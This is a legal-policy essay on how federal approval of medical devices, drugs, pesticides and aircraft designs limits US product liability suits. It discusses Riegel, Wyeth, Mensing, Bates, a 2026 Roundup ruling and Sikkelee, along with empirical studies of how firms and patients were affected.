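The Supreme Court protected approved devices partly because it considered PMA rigorous. *Reassessing the Regulation of High-Risk Medical Device Cases* (Rabin and Picard, 2019) collects several studies that suggest the evidence the FDA reviews is weaker than that view implies.

Dhruva, Bero and Redberg (2009) reviewed 123 studies supporting 78 approved cardiovascular devices. Only 27% of the studies assigned patients to treatments at random, and 14% used blinding, which keeps patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment. For 65% of the devices, approval was based on a single study. About two-thirds of the participants were men and 87% were white, so the results may be less reliable for other patients.

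Rathi and colleagues (2015) examined 286 studies, conducted before and after approval, of 28 devices that the FDA approved in 2010 and 2011. Industry had funded every premarket study. About three-quarters of the studies lacked blinding, and nearly half had no comparison group, which makes it hard to tell whether patients would have done as well with another treatment. The pivotal studies, which are meant to prove safety and effectiveness, generally enrolled fewer than 300 patients and often tracked their main outcome for a year or less.

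Trials of that size can easily miss a rare danger. If a complication affects one patient in 1,000, a trial of 300 people has a 74% chance of seeing no cases. If it affects one in 200, the chance is still 22%. A one-year trial also cannot reveal that a wire tends to break in its third year.

Chang and colleagues (2015) compared what the FDA received from 177 studies of 106 cardiovascular devices with what later appeared in journals. By January 2013 journals had published only 49% of the studies, and a significant number of those differed substantially from the FDA's version in their patients, main outcomes or results. Rabin and Picard worry that firms may have been selective in what they told the FDA. But the firms could instead have given the FDA the full results and published a more favourable version.

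A weak trial may still be better evidence than a 510(k) comparison with an older product. But these findings make it harder to defend a rule that treats approval as settling whether a design is safe enough. In 2009, Rabin supported the legal distinction between approved and cleared devices. Ten years later, he and Picard argued that the case for preemption weakens when substantial new evidence of risk emerges after approval and the FDA has not dealt with it, a position close to Sharkey's.

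Supplements are a particular concern because they often rely on weak clinical data or none. Medtronic introduced the fault in its Sprint Fidelis lead through a supplement, and patients still could not sue over the design.

### More approvals and fewer lawsuits after *Riegel*

*Riegel* created a natural experiment because it protected approved devices but not cleared ones. The decision depended on the wording of a statute, so its timing had little to do with any change in the devices. If firms value protection, we would expect them to have put more devices through PMA afterwards, especially those most likely to injure people and attract lawsuits.

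Gentry and McMichael (2020), in *Responses to Liability Immunization*, tested this by comparing high-risk and low-risk product categories before and after the ruling. Approvals in the high-risk categories increased relative to those in the low-risk ones. The comparison helps rule out causes that would have affected both groups equally, such as faster FDA review overall. In a working paper with the same title, McMichael and Gentry (2019) described firms as filing more PMA applications for high-risk categories. Applications are a better measure of what firms wanted, since approvals also depend on the FDA.

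The result supports the prediction that protection draws firms towards the stricter review, but it could have happened in at least two ways. Some firms may have chosen PMA for devices they would otherwise have sent through 510(k). A device's class normally decides its route, but firms had some choice in Class III. The GAO found that between 2003 and 2007 the FDA cleared 228 Class III submissions through 510(k) and approved 170 original PMA applications. Alternatively, firms may have developed more high-risk products because these now carried less legal risk. Patients would then have had more high-risk devices available, but no device would have received a stricter review than before.

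The GAO's work also suggests another explanation. In 2009 it concluded that the FDA should either reclassify the Class III device types still cleared through 510(k) or require PMA for them. If the FDA began to require PMA applications in a high-risk category, approvals there would have risen even without *Riegel*.

Protection would have to be very valuable to justify the cost of PMA on its own. Rogers cites a survey of 204 mostly early-stage firms that put the average FDA-related costs of a device at $75 million through PMA and $24 million through 510(k). Rogers also cites an estimate that litigation can cost device firms up to 3.8% of revenue. At that rate, a firm would need about $1.3 billion in sales of a product to save the extra $51 million by avoiding all litigation. This calculation is crude, because the two averages cover different kinds of device and *Riegel* does not block every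 suit, but it suggests that protection alone would justify PMA mainly for products that sell very well or are unusually hazardous. The cost of PMA does seem to discourage firms. When the FDA moved device types from Class III to Class II, patent filings and FDA submissions rose by 140–315%.

Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, confirm that the ruling reduced lawsuits. They followed 45 leading device firms from 1995 to 2020 and matched their products to 215,483 cases in 37 multidistrict proceedings, in which federal courts group similar suits before one judge. After 2008, the litigation rate for approved devices fell significantly compared with cleared devices with many injury and malfunction reports. But only 28 of the 2,089 product categories saw any such litigation, so the comparison depends on a small number of disputes.

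Galasso and Luo also found that a firm facing active litigation was about 40% less likely to apply to sell a new device in the affected category in a given year. The estimated reduction was larger when they used *Riegel* to isolate the effect of lawsuits. That method is valid only if the ruling affected new products solely by changing the amount of litigation. Gentry and McMichael's result is a reason to doubt this, since a firm that has never been sued may still launch a device because it expects protection. Part of the larger estimate could reflect that expectation.

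Doctors also seem to have responded. Gentry and McMichael found changes in how doctors treated patients, consistent with liability shifting to them from manufacturers. A patient who cannot sue the manufacturer may still be able to sue the doctor who chose or implanted the device, and the doctor's insurer may then pay for some of the harm.

### Whether protected firms took less care

If lawsuits prompt firms to work on safety, then a ruling that blocks lawsuits should lead to less of that work. Galasso and Luo found some evidence that lawsuits do prompt it. Devices that firms introduced during litigation had fewer reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions than earlier devices, and those introduced after it ended had fewer still. Deaths and injuries also fell as a share of all reports. But Galasso and Luo did not know how many patients received each device, and doctors may have used the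 later devices less often or avoided them in the sickest patients.

Patents offer a check that does not depend on usage. Galasso and Luo searched the titles and abstracts of 114,000 device patents for words such as "reliable" and "failure", and classed 6.58% of them as safety-related. During litigation, firms were more likely to file a safety patent, and such patents made up a larger share of their research. Both measures returned to their earlier levels after litigation ended.

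Litigation can keep a safer design from patients for years. A typical proceeding lasted about seven years, and new product applications did not recover until around the second year after it ended. Lawyers advise firms to be careful about redesigning a product during a lawsuit, because plaintiffs may use the new design as evidence that the old one was defective.

Rogers has the most direct evidence on what happens when firms lose legal protection, although it concerns much simpler products. The FDA moved some device types, such as ventilator tubing, from Class II to Class I, which removed most of the remaining requirements. According to Rogers, the manufacturers of many Class II devices had substantial protection from lawsuits in the 1990s, and they lost it when their devices moved to Class I. Reported hospitalisations then fell by 61% to 71% relative to comparable devices. Deaths may have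 fallen by 40% to 70%, but there had been only 0.2 a year per device type before the change.

Larger firms improved safety more than small ones. This fits Shavell's model, in which a firm with few assets has less to lose in court. A group of devices that the FDA reclassified in 2015, when they no longer had special protection to lose, showed no detectable change in safety. Both findings support Rogers's view that fear of lawsuits caused the earlier improvement. But *Lohr* weakened the protection of cleared devices in 1996 whether or not the FDA reclassified them, so it is hard to know how much of the added legal risk came from reclassification.

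It is therefore plausible that protected firms take less care, but the evidence is indirect. Firms seem to have done more for safety when people sued them or when they lost protection. None of these studies measures whether makers of approved devices did less for safety after 2008. Measuring that would require comparing injuries per patient treated before and after *Riegel*, both for approved devices and for cleared devices of similar risk.

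The FDA's public database of adverse events cannot provide those rates, because it does not record how many people use each device. It also lacked many reports, because from 1999 to 2019 the FDA let manufacturers of certain devices file summaries that it did not publish. Galasso and Luo count 5.8 million reports in this hidden system, compared with 8.2 million in the public database over the same period. Products with more public reports were more likely to face litigation, but additional hidden reports made no difference.

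## Approved labels for drugs and pesticides

In the United States, the FDA must approve a prescription drug's label before the drug goes on sale, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must do the same for a pesticide. A patient injured by a brand-name drug can usually still sue over a missing warning, but since a Supreme Court ruling in June 2026, a person who blames a weedkiller for his cancer generally cannot sue on that ground. The FDA demands more evidence than the EPA, so the quality of the review does not explain the difference.

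### *Wyeth*: an approved warning that was too weak

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) concerned Phenergan, an anti-nausea drug that causes irreversible gangrene if it enters an artery. Diana Levine, a professional musician, received it at a clinic in April 2000 during treatment for a migraine. An injection into the muscle did not help, so a physician assistant injected a second dose directly into a vein, a method called IV push. The drug reached an artery, and doctors amputated Levine's hand and then her forearm.

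The label warned that injection into an artery could lead to gangrene and amputation, but it had no specific warning about IV push. Using an IV drip instead almost eliminates the danger, because the saline will not flow properly if the catheter is outside the vein. Levine settled with the clinic and sued the manufacturer, Wyeth. A Vermont jury held Wyeth responsible and set damages at $7.4 million, despite evidence that the physician assistant had exceeded the recommended dose and continued after Levine complained of pain. The judge had told jurors that they could consider Wyeth's compliance with FDA requirements, but that compliance did not prove the warning was adequate.

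Wyeth argued that federal law impliedly preempted the suit. It could not argue express preemption because Congress had never written a preemption clause for prescription drugs. When Congress strengthened drug review in 1962, it provided that the changes would displace state law only where there was a "direct and positive conflict".

Wyeth argued that there was such a conflict because the FDA had approved the label's exact text, so the company could not strengthen the warning without breaking federal law. The Court rejected this argument by 6 votes to 3. An FDA regulation lets a manufacturer add or strengthen a warning as soon as it applies for approval of the change, without waiting for an answer. Wyeth said that the change had to reflect new information, but the Court noted that a new analysis of old data would count. Wyeth had known of one such amputation since 1967, and Levine presented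 evidence of at least 20 before her own. The company could have analysed these reports and changed the label.

The FDA could have rejected the new warning afterwards, but the Court required "clear evidence" that it would have done so, and Wyeth had none. The trial judge had found that neither the agency nor the company gave more than passing attention to the choice between IV push and a drip.

Wyeth also argued that Congress wanted experts, not juries, to balance a drug's risks and benefits. The FDA had taken a similar position in the introduction to a 2006 labelling rule, which described its requirements as both a minimum and a maximum. The Court gave this statement no weight, because the FDA had not let the states comment on it and had reversed a longstanding policy without a reasoned explanation. The Court also doubted that the FDA could monitor drug safety alone, because it had limited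 resources to cover 11,000 drugs and manufacturers knew more about their own products, especially once patients were using them. The Court added that lawsuits could uncover dangers the FDA had missed.

Approval can still protect a firm in some cases. Justice Breyer, who joined the majority, added that the FDA might issue a specific regulation making a label's warnings the maximum allowed as well as the minimum required, and that such a regulation could preempt state law.

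### What counts as clear evidence

In *Merck Sharp & Dohme v. Albrecht* (2019), the Supreme Court explained what a manufacturer has to prove. More than 500 patients who took Merck's osteoporosis drug Fosamax had suffered unusual thigh bone fractures. In 2008 Merck had asked the FDA to let it add a precaution about "stress fractures". The FDA refused, calling the justification inadequate, but in 2011 it required a warning about the thigh fractures. Merck argued that the refusal proved it could not have warned patients sooner. The patients replied that the FDA had objected to Merck's wording, which suggested a much less serious injury.

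The Court held that a manufacturer must show that it fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning and that the FDA replied that it would not approve the warning. A judge decides whether the evidence is sufficient, because the question mainly concerns the legal effect of the agency's actions. The Court returned the case to the lower courts without deciding whether Merck had met the test.

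This test gives firms a reason to be candid. A manufacturer that withholds evidence of a danger cannot show that it fully informed the FDA, so it can still be sued. The rule is similar to Sharkey's proposal for implied preemption.

### The generic-drug exception

*Wyeth* depends on the manufacturer's power to change its own label. Generic drug makers lack that power because federal law requires their labels to match the brand-name drug's label. In *PLIVA, Inc. v. Mensing*, a 2011 U.S. Supreme Court case, patients alleged that generic metoclopramide, a stomach drug, had given them tardive dyskinesia, which causes involuntary movements. They said the manufacturers knew, or should have known, that the label did not adequately warn of the risk from long-term use.

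The manufacturers acknowledged that they could have asked the FDA for help in changing the label, according to the trade publication Pink Sheet. The Court held, 5 to 4, that the patients' claims failed anyway. State law required a safer label, but the firms could not lawfully strengthen the label on their own, and asking the FDA for a safer one would not have satisfied state law.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Mutual Pharma. v. Bartlett* (2013) extended the exception to claims about a drug's design. Karen Bartlett took sulindac, a generic painkiller, and developed toxic epidermal necrolysis, a skin reaction that left her severely disfigured and nearly blind. The drug's label at the time did not specifically mention the condition. A jury awarded her over $21 million for a design defect. However, a generic drug must have the same active ingredient as the original, so its maker cannot redesign it.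 The Court reasoned that the manufacturer could have met its duty under New Hampshire law only by strengthening the label, which federal law prohibited.

The appeals court had suggested that the firm could obey both laws by not selling sulindac. The Supreme Court rejected this reasoning because a firm could avoid almost any conflict between state and federal law by leaving the market. Justice Sotomayor (2013), dissenting, thought that the majority had extended *Mensing* unnecessarily and unwisely.

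Generic drugs account for about nine in ten American prescriptions, so the exception for generics covers far more prescriptions than the rule in *Wyeth*. A patient's right to sue can depend on whether the pharmacist supplied the brand-name or generic version, even though the FDA approved the same warning for both.

### Michigan's bar on drug suits

Michigan lawmakers made FDA approval a nearly complete defence for both brand-name and generic drug manufacturers. Under a 1995 statute that took effect in 1996, a drug was not defective, and its manufacturer or seller was not liable, if the FDA had approved it as safe and effective. The drug and its label also had to comply with that approval when they left the firm's control.

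The statute made exceptions for fraud and bribery. A patient could sue if the firm had intentionally withheld required information from the FDA or misrepresented it, and the agency would otherwise have refused or withdrawn approval. A patient could also sue if the firm had bribed an FDA official.

The fraud exception was hard to use because *Buckman* had restricted claims that a firm deceived the FDA. In *Garcia v. Wyeth-Ayerst Laboratories* (2004), the federal appeals court that covers Michigan held that a patient could use the exception only if the federal government itself had found fraud. Another appeals court allowed Michigan patients to sue over Rezulin, a diabetes drug withdrawn because of liver failures. The Supreme Court split 4 to 4 in that case in 2008, leaving the disagreement unresolved.

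Michigan residents could not always avoid the statute by suing in another state. In *Rowe v. Hoffmann-La Roche* (2007), New Jersey's Supreme Court applied Michigan law to a Michigan man's claim over the acne drug Accutane, although the manufacturer was based in New Jersey. In 2011, a Michigan appeals court held that the statute also barred the state from recovering what its Medicaid programme had spent on Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck had withdrawn because of heart risks.

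Supporters of the bar had hoped that it would help the state's drug industry. Pfizer nevertheless announced in 2007 that it would close its large research site in Ann Arbor. Democrats in the state House passed repeal bills in the 2000s, but the Republican Senate did not approve them. Democrats won both chambers and kept the governorship in the 2022 elections, and in 2023 they repealed the bar, effective February 2024. Supporters of repeal argued that no other state gave drug manufacturers such broad protection, and that injured residents had no remedy while patients elsewhere could sue over the same drug. Michigan kept a weaker rule, which presumes that a firm is not liable if it complied with government standards but lets the claimant rebut the presumption.

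Michigan's bar on drug lawsuits probably had little effect on how carefully firms tested or labelled their drugs. Michigan has about 3% of the American population, and firms sell the same drug with the same label nationwide, so lawsuits in other states still gave them reasons to take care. Michigan residents benefited from that care but lost the right to compensation. A nationwide bar could affect safety much more.

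### What the EPA reviews

The Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA) requires pesticides, which legally include weedkillers, to be registered with the EPA before sale. Congress passed the law in 1947, when the government had little power to refuse a registration, and strengthened it considerably in 1972.

A pesticide manufacturer submits the product's formula, information about its possible harms, test results and a proposed label to the EPA. The agency specifies the data it needs, and its scientists evaluate the results, but it does not normally run the toxicity studies itself. To register the pesticide, the EPA must conclude that the product will not generally cause unreasonable harm to people or the environment, taking costs and benefits into account. The label must contain all necessary health warnings and nothing false or misleading. A pesticide whose label doesn't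 meet these requirements is "misbranded", and selling it is illegal.

The EPA usually does not check whether a pesticide works. In 1978, Congress let it waive that part of the review so it could concentrate on health and environmental dangers, and the agency issued a general waiver the next year.

After a pesticide is registered, its manufacturer must tell the EPA about new evidence of unreasonable harm. The agency can demand further studies, require new wording on the label or cancel the registration. It can also suspend sales immediately if there is an imminent hazard. It must review each registration every 15 years. Despite these extensive powers, the agency relies heavily on manufacturers for new data.

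### *Bates*: peanuts and parallel duties

In *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences LLC* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court considered claims about Strongarm, a weedkiller that the EPA had registered in March 2000. The label recommended it for "all areas where peanuts are grown". Twenty-nine Texas farmers alleged that it stunted their peanuts and failed to control the weeds. Their soil had a pH of at least 7.2, and they said Dow knew or should have known that Strongarm would damage peanuts in soil that alkaline. Before the next season, the EPA approved a new label warning against using Strongarm in such soil, for sale in Texas and two neighbouring states.

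FIFRA's preemption clause forbids states to impose labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. A federal appeals court had rejected nearly all the farmers' claims, reasoning that a verdict against Dow would give it a strong incentive to change the label. The Supreme Court rejected that test because a requirement is a rule that a firm must obey, and a verdict may merely encourage a firm to change its label. Claims about defective design, defective manufacture, careless testing and broken express promises could go ahead because none of them depended on a rule about labels.

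The fraud and failure-to-warn claims did involve labelling rules, but the Court held that those claims could proceed if the state duty was equivalent to FIFRA's ban on misbranding. This is the parallel-claim rule from *Lohr*, and the Court asked the appeals court to decide whether Texas law met it.

### *Durnell*: a missing cancer warning

John Durnell used Roundup, Monsanto's weedkiller, for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a blood cancer. He sued in Missouri in 2019, alleging that Monsanto should have put a cancer warning on the label. A jury awarded him $1.25 million. A Missouri appeals court upheld the verdict, reasoning that state law and FIFRA both required adequate warnings.

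The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* on 25 June 2026, by 7 votes to 2. Justice Kavanaugh's majority opinion noted that the EPA had approved Roundup's label without a cancer warning in 1974. Since 1991, the agency had repeatedly concluded that glyphosate, then the product's active ingredient, was unlikely to cause cancer. It reached the same conclusion when it reviewed glyphosate again after the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified the chemical as probably carcinogenic in 2015. Regulators in Canada, Australia, Japan and the European Union agreed with the EPA.

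Once the EPA has approved a label, the manufacturer must use it until the agency approves or requires a change. The majority therefore treated the approved label as a federal requirement. Durnell's claim would have required Monsanto to add a warning to that label, so the clause preempted the claim.

The majority called *Riegel* "dispositive" because the device statute has a nearly identical clause and the Court had already treated approval of a device as a federal requirement. The majority thought *Bates* did not help Durnell because the farmers in that case had complained about how well a pesticide worked. The EPA had not reviewed that, but it does review health warnings.

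Durnell worried about evidence that emerges after approval. The majority answered that manufacturers must report such evidence, that the EPA can respond to it, and that anyone can petition the agency to act and then challenge its decision in court. A successful petition could protect future users but would not compensate Durnell. He, his insurer or a public programme would have to pay the costs that the jury had assigned to Monsanto.

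Manufacturers can also get protection more easily under *Durnell* than under *Albrecht*. A drug manufacturer must show that it fully informed the FDA and that the agency refused the warning, while a pesticide manufacturer does not have to show that it ever proposed one. A pesticide manufacturer can face civil and criminal penalties for withholding new evidence of harm, but the government is responsible for enforcing the duty to disclose it.

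### Justice Jackson's dissent

Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Gorsuch, thought the majority had identified the wrong federal requirement. In her view, FIFRA requires a manufacturer not to sell a misbranded pesticide, and the EPA's approval of a label is only evidence of compliance. She concluded that Durnell had a valid parallel claim because Missouri's duty to give adequate warnings was equivalent to the federal duty.

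She relied on a provision that registration is never a defence to an offence under FIFRA. Under that provision, registration is only "prima facie evidence" that the product and its label comply, and a challenger can rebut it. She reasoned that approval cannot settle what the law requires if an approved label can still break the law. The device statute has no similar provision, so she considered *Riegel* a poor guide.

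The majority replied that the provision concerned only the EPA's own enforcement actions, and the government's lawyer told the Court that the EPA does not penalise a firm for using its approved label. Jackson had a good counterexample. In 1999 the EPA approved a label with no leak warning for another Roundup product. It then found that the product could leak or spray onto people who followed the directions, and fined Monsanto for selling a misbranded pesticide. The majority did not discuss the case, but argued that even such an enforcement action would not remove preemption.

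The justices also disagreed about whether Monsanto could have added a cancer warning without the EPA's approval. Jackson cited at least six occasions when the EPA let manufacturers add state-specific cancer warnings as "minor modifications", without prior approval. One of the manufacturers was a subsidiary of Bayer, Monsanto's parent company. The majority read the EPA's rules as requiring approval for any cancer warning. It added that Durnell's claim would fail either way, because the EPA had not required the warning and a state could not add to the federal requirements.

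### Which pesticide claims survive

*Durnell* is about labels, and it leaves in place the holding in *Bates* that claims about design, manufacturing, testing and express promises do not impose labelling requirements. A user who can prove that a weedkiller's formula was unreasonably dangerous may therefore still have a case. Claims that a product did not work, or that it damaged crops, have a better chance than claims about missing health warnings. A claimant could still sue a firm for leaving out a warning that the EPA required. States can also restrict a pesticide's use or ban its sale.

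For most Roundup claimants, these options are a poor substitute for a failure-to-warn claim. Hjelmaas concludes in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings* that the ruling ends the primary legal theory behind thousands of cases.

Lawyers have described the ruling's scope differently. Hjelmaas treats all claims that a registered pesticide needed a cancer warning as preempted. *Supreme Court Reinforces EPA's Primary Role in Pesticide Labeling* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, describes a narrower rule covering health warnings that the EPA had considered and found unnecessary after assessing the data. The difference would matter if a pesticide caused a disease that the EPA had never investigated. The majority said Monsanto was relying on a specific EPA decision about cancer warnings, which supports the narrower reading. But it also treated every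 approved label as the agency's judgment that no necessary warning was missing, and that would protect a manufacturer even if the EPA had not considered the disease.

### Why wording mattered more than rigour

| Product | Express preemption clause? | Can the maker strengthen a warning before the agency agrees? | Can a user sue over a missing warning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand-name prescription drug | No | Yes, to reflect new information | Usually |
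| Generic prescription drug | No | No | Generally not |
| Registered pesticide | Yes | Not for a cancer warning, according to the *Durnell* majority | Not if the EPA-approved label omits a health warning |
| Device with premarket approval | Yes | Sometimes | Generally not |

If thorough reviews protected firms from liability, brand-name drug manufacturers would have a strong claim to that protection. They must prove in clinical trials that the drug works, while pesticide manufacturers usually do not have to prove effectiveness to the EPA. The Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court split over Roundup cancer warning lawsuit* (2026) reports that Durnell's lawyer said at the hearing that the FDA receives much more rigorous data than the EPA before approval, yet an approved drug can still be misbranded. He argued that pesticide users should not have less protection when their regulator has less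 information.

This is a sensible policy argument, but the clause the majority was interpreting does not mention the quality of the review. The justices also did not examine the quality of the EPA's work on glyphosate. The majority cited but did not discuss a 2022 federal appeals court ruling that vacated the agency's 2020 decision on the chemical because the evidence did not adequately support its cancer finding.

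The clause also affects how much a firm's control over its label matters. Without a clause, as with drugs, the manufacturer must prove that state and federal law conflict, so its power to strengthen a warning can decide the case. With a clause, the court asks whether the state is adding to the federal requirements, and the manufacturer can win even if federal law would have let it give the warning. People injured by approved devices or registered pesticides therefore get no help from *Wyeth*.

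The depth of a review matters when courts apply a preemption clause, as the contrast between *Lohr* and *Riegel* shows. The *Durnell* majority similarly distinguished *Bates* by asking which claims on the label the EPA had reviewed. But even a very thorough review gives a firm no express protection if Congress has not written such a clause.

### Other industries

The majority noted that several other federal statutes contain similar clauses, including those covering meat, poultry, egg products, over-the-counter drugs, cosmetics and nutrition labels on food. The law firm Dechert expects companies in these industries to benefit.

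Meat and poultry are a fairly close parallel to pesticides, because the Department of Agriculture also approves many of their labels before sale. Makers of over-the-counter drugs and cosmetics have weaker protection from suits. Congress preempted certain state requirements for these products in 1997, but it added that the change did not affect anyone's liability under state product liability law, as the Court observed in *Wyeth*. The 1997 law therefore does not stop an injured customer from suing, though *Durnell* may help these firms against other suits, such as claims by uninjured customers that a label misled them.

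## Aircraft type certificates in court

Congress never wrote a preemption clause for aircraft design. The clause it added for airlines in 1978 covers their prices, routes and services. A manufacturer sued after a crash must therefore argue that approval by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) displaces state law by implication, much as Wyeth argued about its drug label. Federal judges have called the FAA's review "intensive and painstaking", but they have mostly let injured people sue.

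### What the certificate attests

The FAA issues a type certificate when it finds that a design meets its minimum safety standards. The certificate covers the design's specifications, dimensions, materials and operating limits. A manufacturer generally cannot produce an aircraft or engine without one. The manufacturer also needs a production certificate, which shows that its factory can reproduce the approved design, and each finished aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate before it may fly.

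The manufacturer does most of the testing. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court cited one manufacturer's estimate that certifying a new wide-body airliner took about 300,000 engineering drawings and changes, 2,000 engineering reports, 80 major ground tests and 1,600 hours of flight tests. The FAA, which had fewer than 400 engineers, spot-checked manufacturers' work and delegated some of the review to the manufacturers' own engineers, a practice that came under scrutiny after the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

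Avco's *Appendix* (2019), a set of court rulings that the engine manufacturer filed with the Supreme Court, shows that some FAA standards are much more specific than others. An electric ignition system must have at least two igniters, but the fuel system rule requires only that the engine receive an "appropriate mixture" of fuel in all flight conditions. The manufacturer chooses how to achieve that, and its choice becomes part of the certified design.

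After that, the firm needs approval for any change. A minor change, which has no appreciable effect on airworthiness, can go through a simpler procedure. A major change requires an amended or supplemental certificate.

### The carburetor in *Sikkelee*

*Sikkelee v. Precision Airmotive* concerned four bolts that held together the two halves of a carburetor, the part that mixes fuel with air. Lycoming, a division of Avco, had received a type certificate for the aircraft's engine in 1966. The FAA first required safety wire to keep the bolts from loosening, but later let Lycoming use lock-tab washers instead.

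The carburetor screws still came loose, and the FAA wrote to Lycoming about 16 incidents in 1971. By the next year it had forwarded 45 reports. It asked what the company proposed to do, and noted in a memorandum that the certificate holder was responsible for correcting such problems. In 1973 Lycoming issued a bulletin telling mechanics to check the screws, and to replace the gasket and retighten them if they were loose and fuel was leaking. In 2004 Precision Airmotive, which had taken over the carburetor line, told Lycoming that screws were still loosening, especially on the Cessna 172, and suggested evaluating a different way to attach the parts.

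David Sikkelee rented a Cessna 172 in July 2005 and crashed shortly after takeoff in North Carolina. He died, and his brother was severely injured. Lycoming had built the plane's engine, and Kelly Aerospace had rebuilt the carburetor in 2004, following the certified design. Sikkelee's widow, Jill, sued under the law of Pennsylvania, where the engine was built. She argued that vibration had loosened the carburetor's bolts and let fuel escape, and that safety wire would have prevented it. Lycoming's experts disputed the cause of the crash.

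### Whether the certificate settles the standard of care

In 2010 the trial court dismissed Sikkelee's claims because of *Abdullah v. American Airlines* (1999). In that case the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania, had held that federal law occupied the field of aviation safety. Under this kind of holding, called field preemption, states may not set their own standards, even ones that match the federal standards. Victims could still claim damages under state law, but they had to prove that the defendant had broken a federal standard. So Sikkelee rewrote her complaint to rely on FAA regulations.

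Shortly before trial, the court became concerned that it could not turn those regulations into a workable standard of care. In 2014 it ruled that the type certificate itself proved that Lycoming had met the federal standard, which ended the design claims. The judge wrote that his holdings probably had little to do with what Congress intended, and he let the Third Circuit consider the question before any trial.

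The Third Circuit asked the FAA for its opinion. Jones Day's *Deciphering Sikkelee*, a law firm's commentary for manufacturers, quotes the agency's reply of September 2015. The FAA said that federal law required uniform national standards for every aspect of aviation safety, including design, and so displaced state standards of care. In the agency's view, a certificate would defeat a claim only if the FAA had expressly approved the feature that the victim criticised. If the FAA had left that feature to the manufacturer, a court could decide whether the design met the federal standard.

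In April 2016 the Third Circuit rejected a federal standard of care for aircraft design. It limited *Abdullah*, which concerned a crew that did not warn passengers about turbulence, to operations in the air. FAA rules forbid anyone to operate an aircraft in a "careless or reckless manner", a standard that a jury can readily apply, but the court found no equivalent rule for aircraft design. The design regulations set out how a manufacturer obtains a certificate, and many are narrow technical specifications.

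The court also relied on the history of air-crash suits, in which judges had long applied ordinary tort law and treated a certificate as only part of the evidence. In 1958, Congress copied the main certification provisions of the Federal Aviation Act word for word from a 1938 law that had not blocked such suits. The Act describes the FAA's standards as "minimum" and preserves other legal remedies. The court thought it would be perverse to read the Act as giving near-complete immunity to an industry that Congress believed needed stricter regulation.

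### The manufacturers' case for uniform standards

Hoffman (2016) reported that Boeing and Airbus filed a joint brief supporting Lycoming's request for a rehearing. The law firm Cozen O'Connor warned that manufacturers could face unpredictable standards that varied by state. AINonline's *Federal Preemption Narrowed for Aviation Product Manufacturers in Sikkelee v Precision Decision* (2016) raised the same concern for suppliers.

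A manufacturer cannot sensibly build one Cessna for Pennsylvania and another for Texas. If a jury in one state finds lock tabs defective and a jury in another finds the alternative defective, the firm may lose in court whichever design it chooses. Even without conflicting verdicts, the state with the strictest law could influence designs for the whole country.

This is a reasonable argument for a national liability law, but a weaker account of the law Congress had passed. The Supreme Court said in 1972 that Congress would need to legislate if it wanted uniform rules for aviation accident claims. A 1992 bill would have created much of that uniformity for small aircraft, but it failed. Manufacturers had also operated under differing state laws for decades. According to Jones Day, no federal appeals court had held that federal law occupied the whole field of aviation product liability, and in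 1993 the Tenth Circuit had described certification as "a minimum check on safety".

### Whether Lycoming could have changed the design

After the 2016 ruling, Lycoming could still argue that this particular claim conflicted with federal law. The company compared itself with the generic drug makers in *Mensing* and *Bartlett* because, under its certificate, it could not replace the lock tabs without the FAA's approval. The trial court agreed in 2017.

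The Third Circuit reversed that decision in October 2018, by 2 votes to 1. Judge Shwartz, writing for the majority, compared Lycoming with the brand-name manufacturer in *Wyeth*. Unlike a generic manufacturer, which has to copy someone else's drug, Lycoming controlled its own design and had often obtained approval to change it. It therefore needed clear evidence that the FAA would have refused the change. The record suggested that the FAA would have allowed it, since the agency had asked Lycoming to propose a solution and had once required the wire that Sikkelee wanted.

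Judge Roth's dissent emphasized that an aircraft manufacturer must wait for approval of even a minor change, while a brand-name drug manufacturer can strengthen a warning as the FDA considers it. She read *Mensing* as making this difference decisive, because the Supreme Court had asked what the firm could do independently and had refused to speculate about what an agency might allow. On her reading, it did not matter whether the FAA would probably have approved a change.

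Roth's reading fits the wording of *Mensing* better. It also fits the Third Circuit's own 2016 opinion, which had said that the mere possibility of FAA approval did not make it possible to obey both laws. Bexis (2018), on a blog for defence lawyers, noted the contrast between the two rulings. But the majority pointed out that under Roth's dissent, a firm could learn that its certified part was dangerous, never ask to change it, and then use the lack of permission as a defence. It thought this would leave manufacturers with little incentive to correct problems.

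In 2018, Sikkelee lost one of her claims, which alleged that Lycoming broke an FAA rule by failing to report the defect. All three judges agreed that she could not base a negligence suit on that federal duty. The court cited *Buckman*, the ruling on firms that deceive the FDA.

The decision allowed her design claims against Lycoming to go to a jury, and the Supreme Court declined to review it in 2020. The certificate had not made Lycoming immune, but arguments about it had kept the design from a jury for 11 years after she sued. Kelly had settled with her for $2 million.

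The litigation also gives manufacturers a reason to seek more detailed certificates. Jones Day advised them in 2016 that designs were more vulnerable to lawsuits where the certificate left choices to the manufacturer. If a manufacturer responds by submitting more of its design to the FAA, the agency has more opportunity to find faults, provided it has enough engineers to review the submission.

### The 18-year limit on suits

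Congress directly restricted lawsuits over small aircraft in the General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994, which bars suits against a manufacturer over accidents more than 18 years after the aircraft was delivered. The act applies to aircraft with fewer than 20 passenger seats that were not carrying passengers on a scheduled service at the time. Small planes can fly for decades, and Congress wanted to limit what manufacturers called the "long tail" of liability.

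The 18-year period starts again for a newly installed part. This matters in cases like Sikkelee's, where the engine was 36 years old but Kelly had recently joined the halves of the carburetor with its own replacement parts. The Third Circuit also treated the Act as evidence that Congress expected design suits to continue, since a deadline for those suits would serve little purpose if federal law had already barred them.

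A manufacturer loses the protection if it knowingly misled the FAA or withheld required information from it. The information must be relevant to the aircraft's performance, maintenance or operation, and causally related to the victim's injury. The victim has to set out specific facts in the complaint and then prove them. This exception lets victims use a firm's dishonesty towards its regulator, which *Buckman* largely barred device patients from doing. But it only removes the deadline, so the victim still needs a valid claim under state law.

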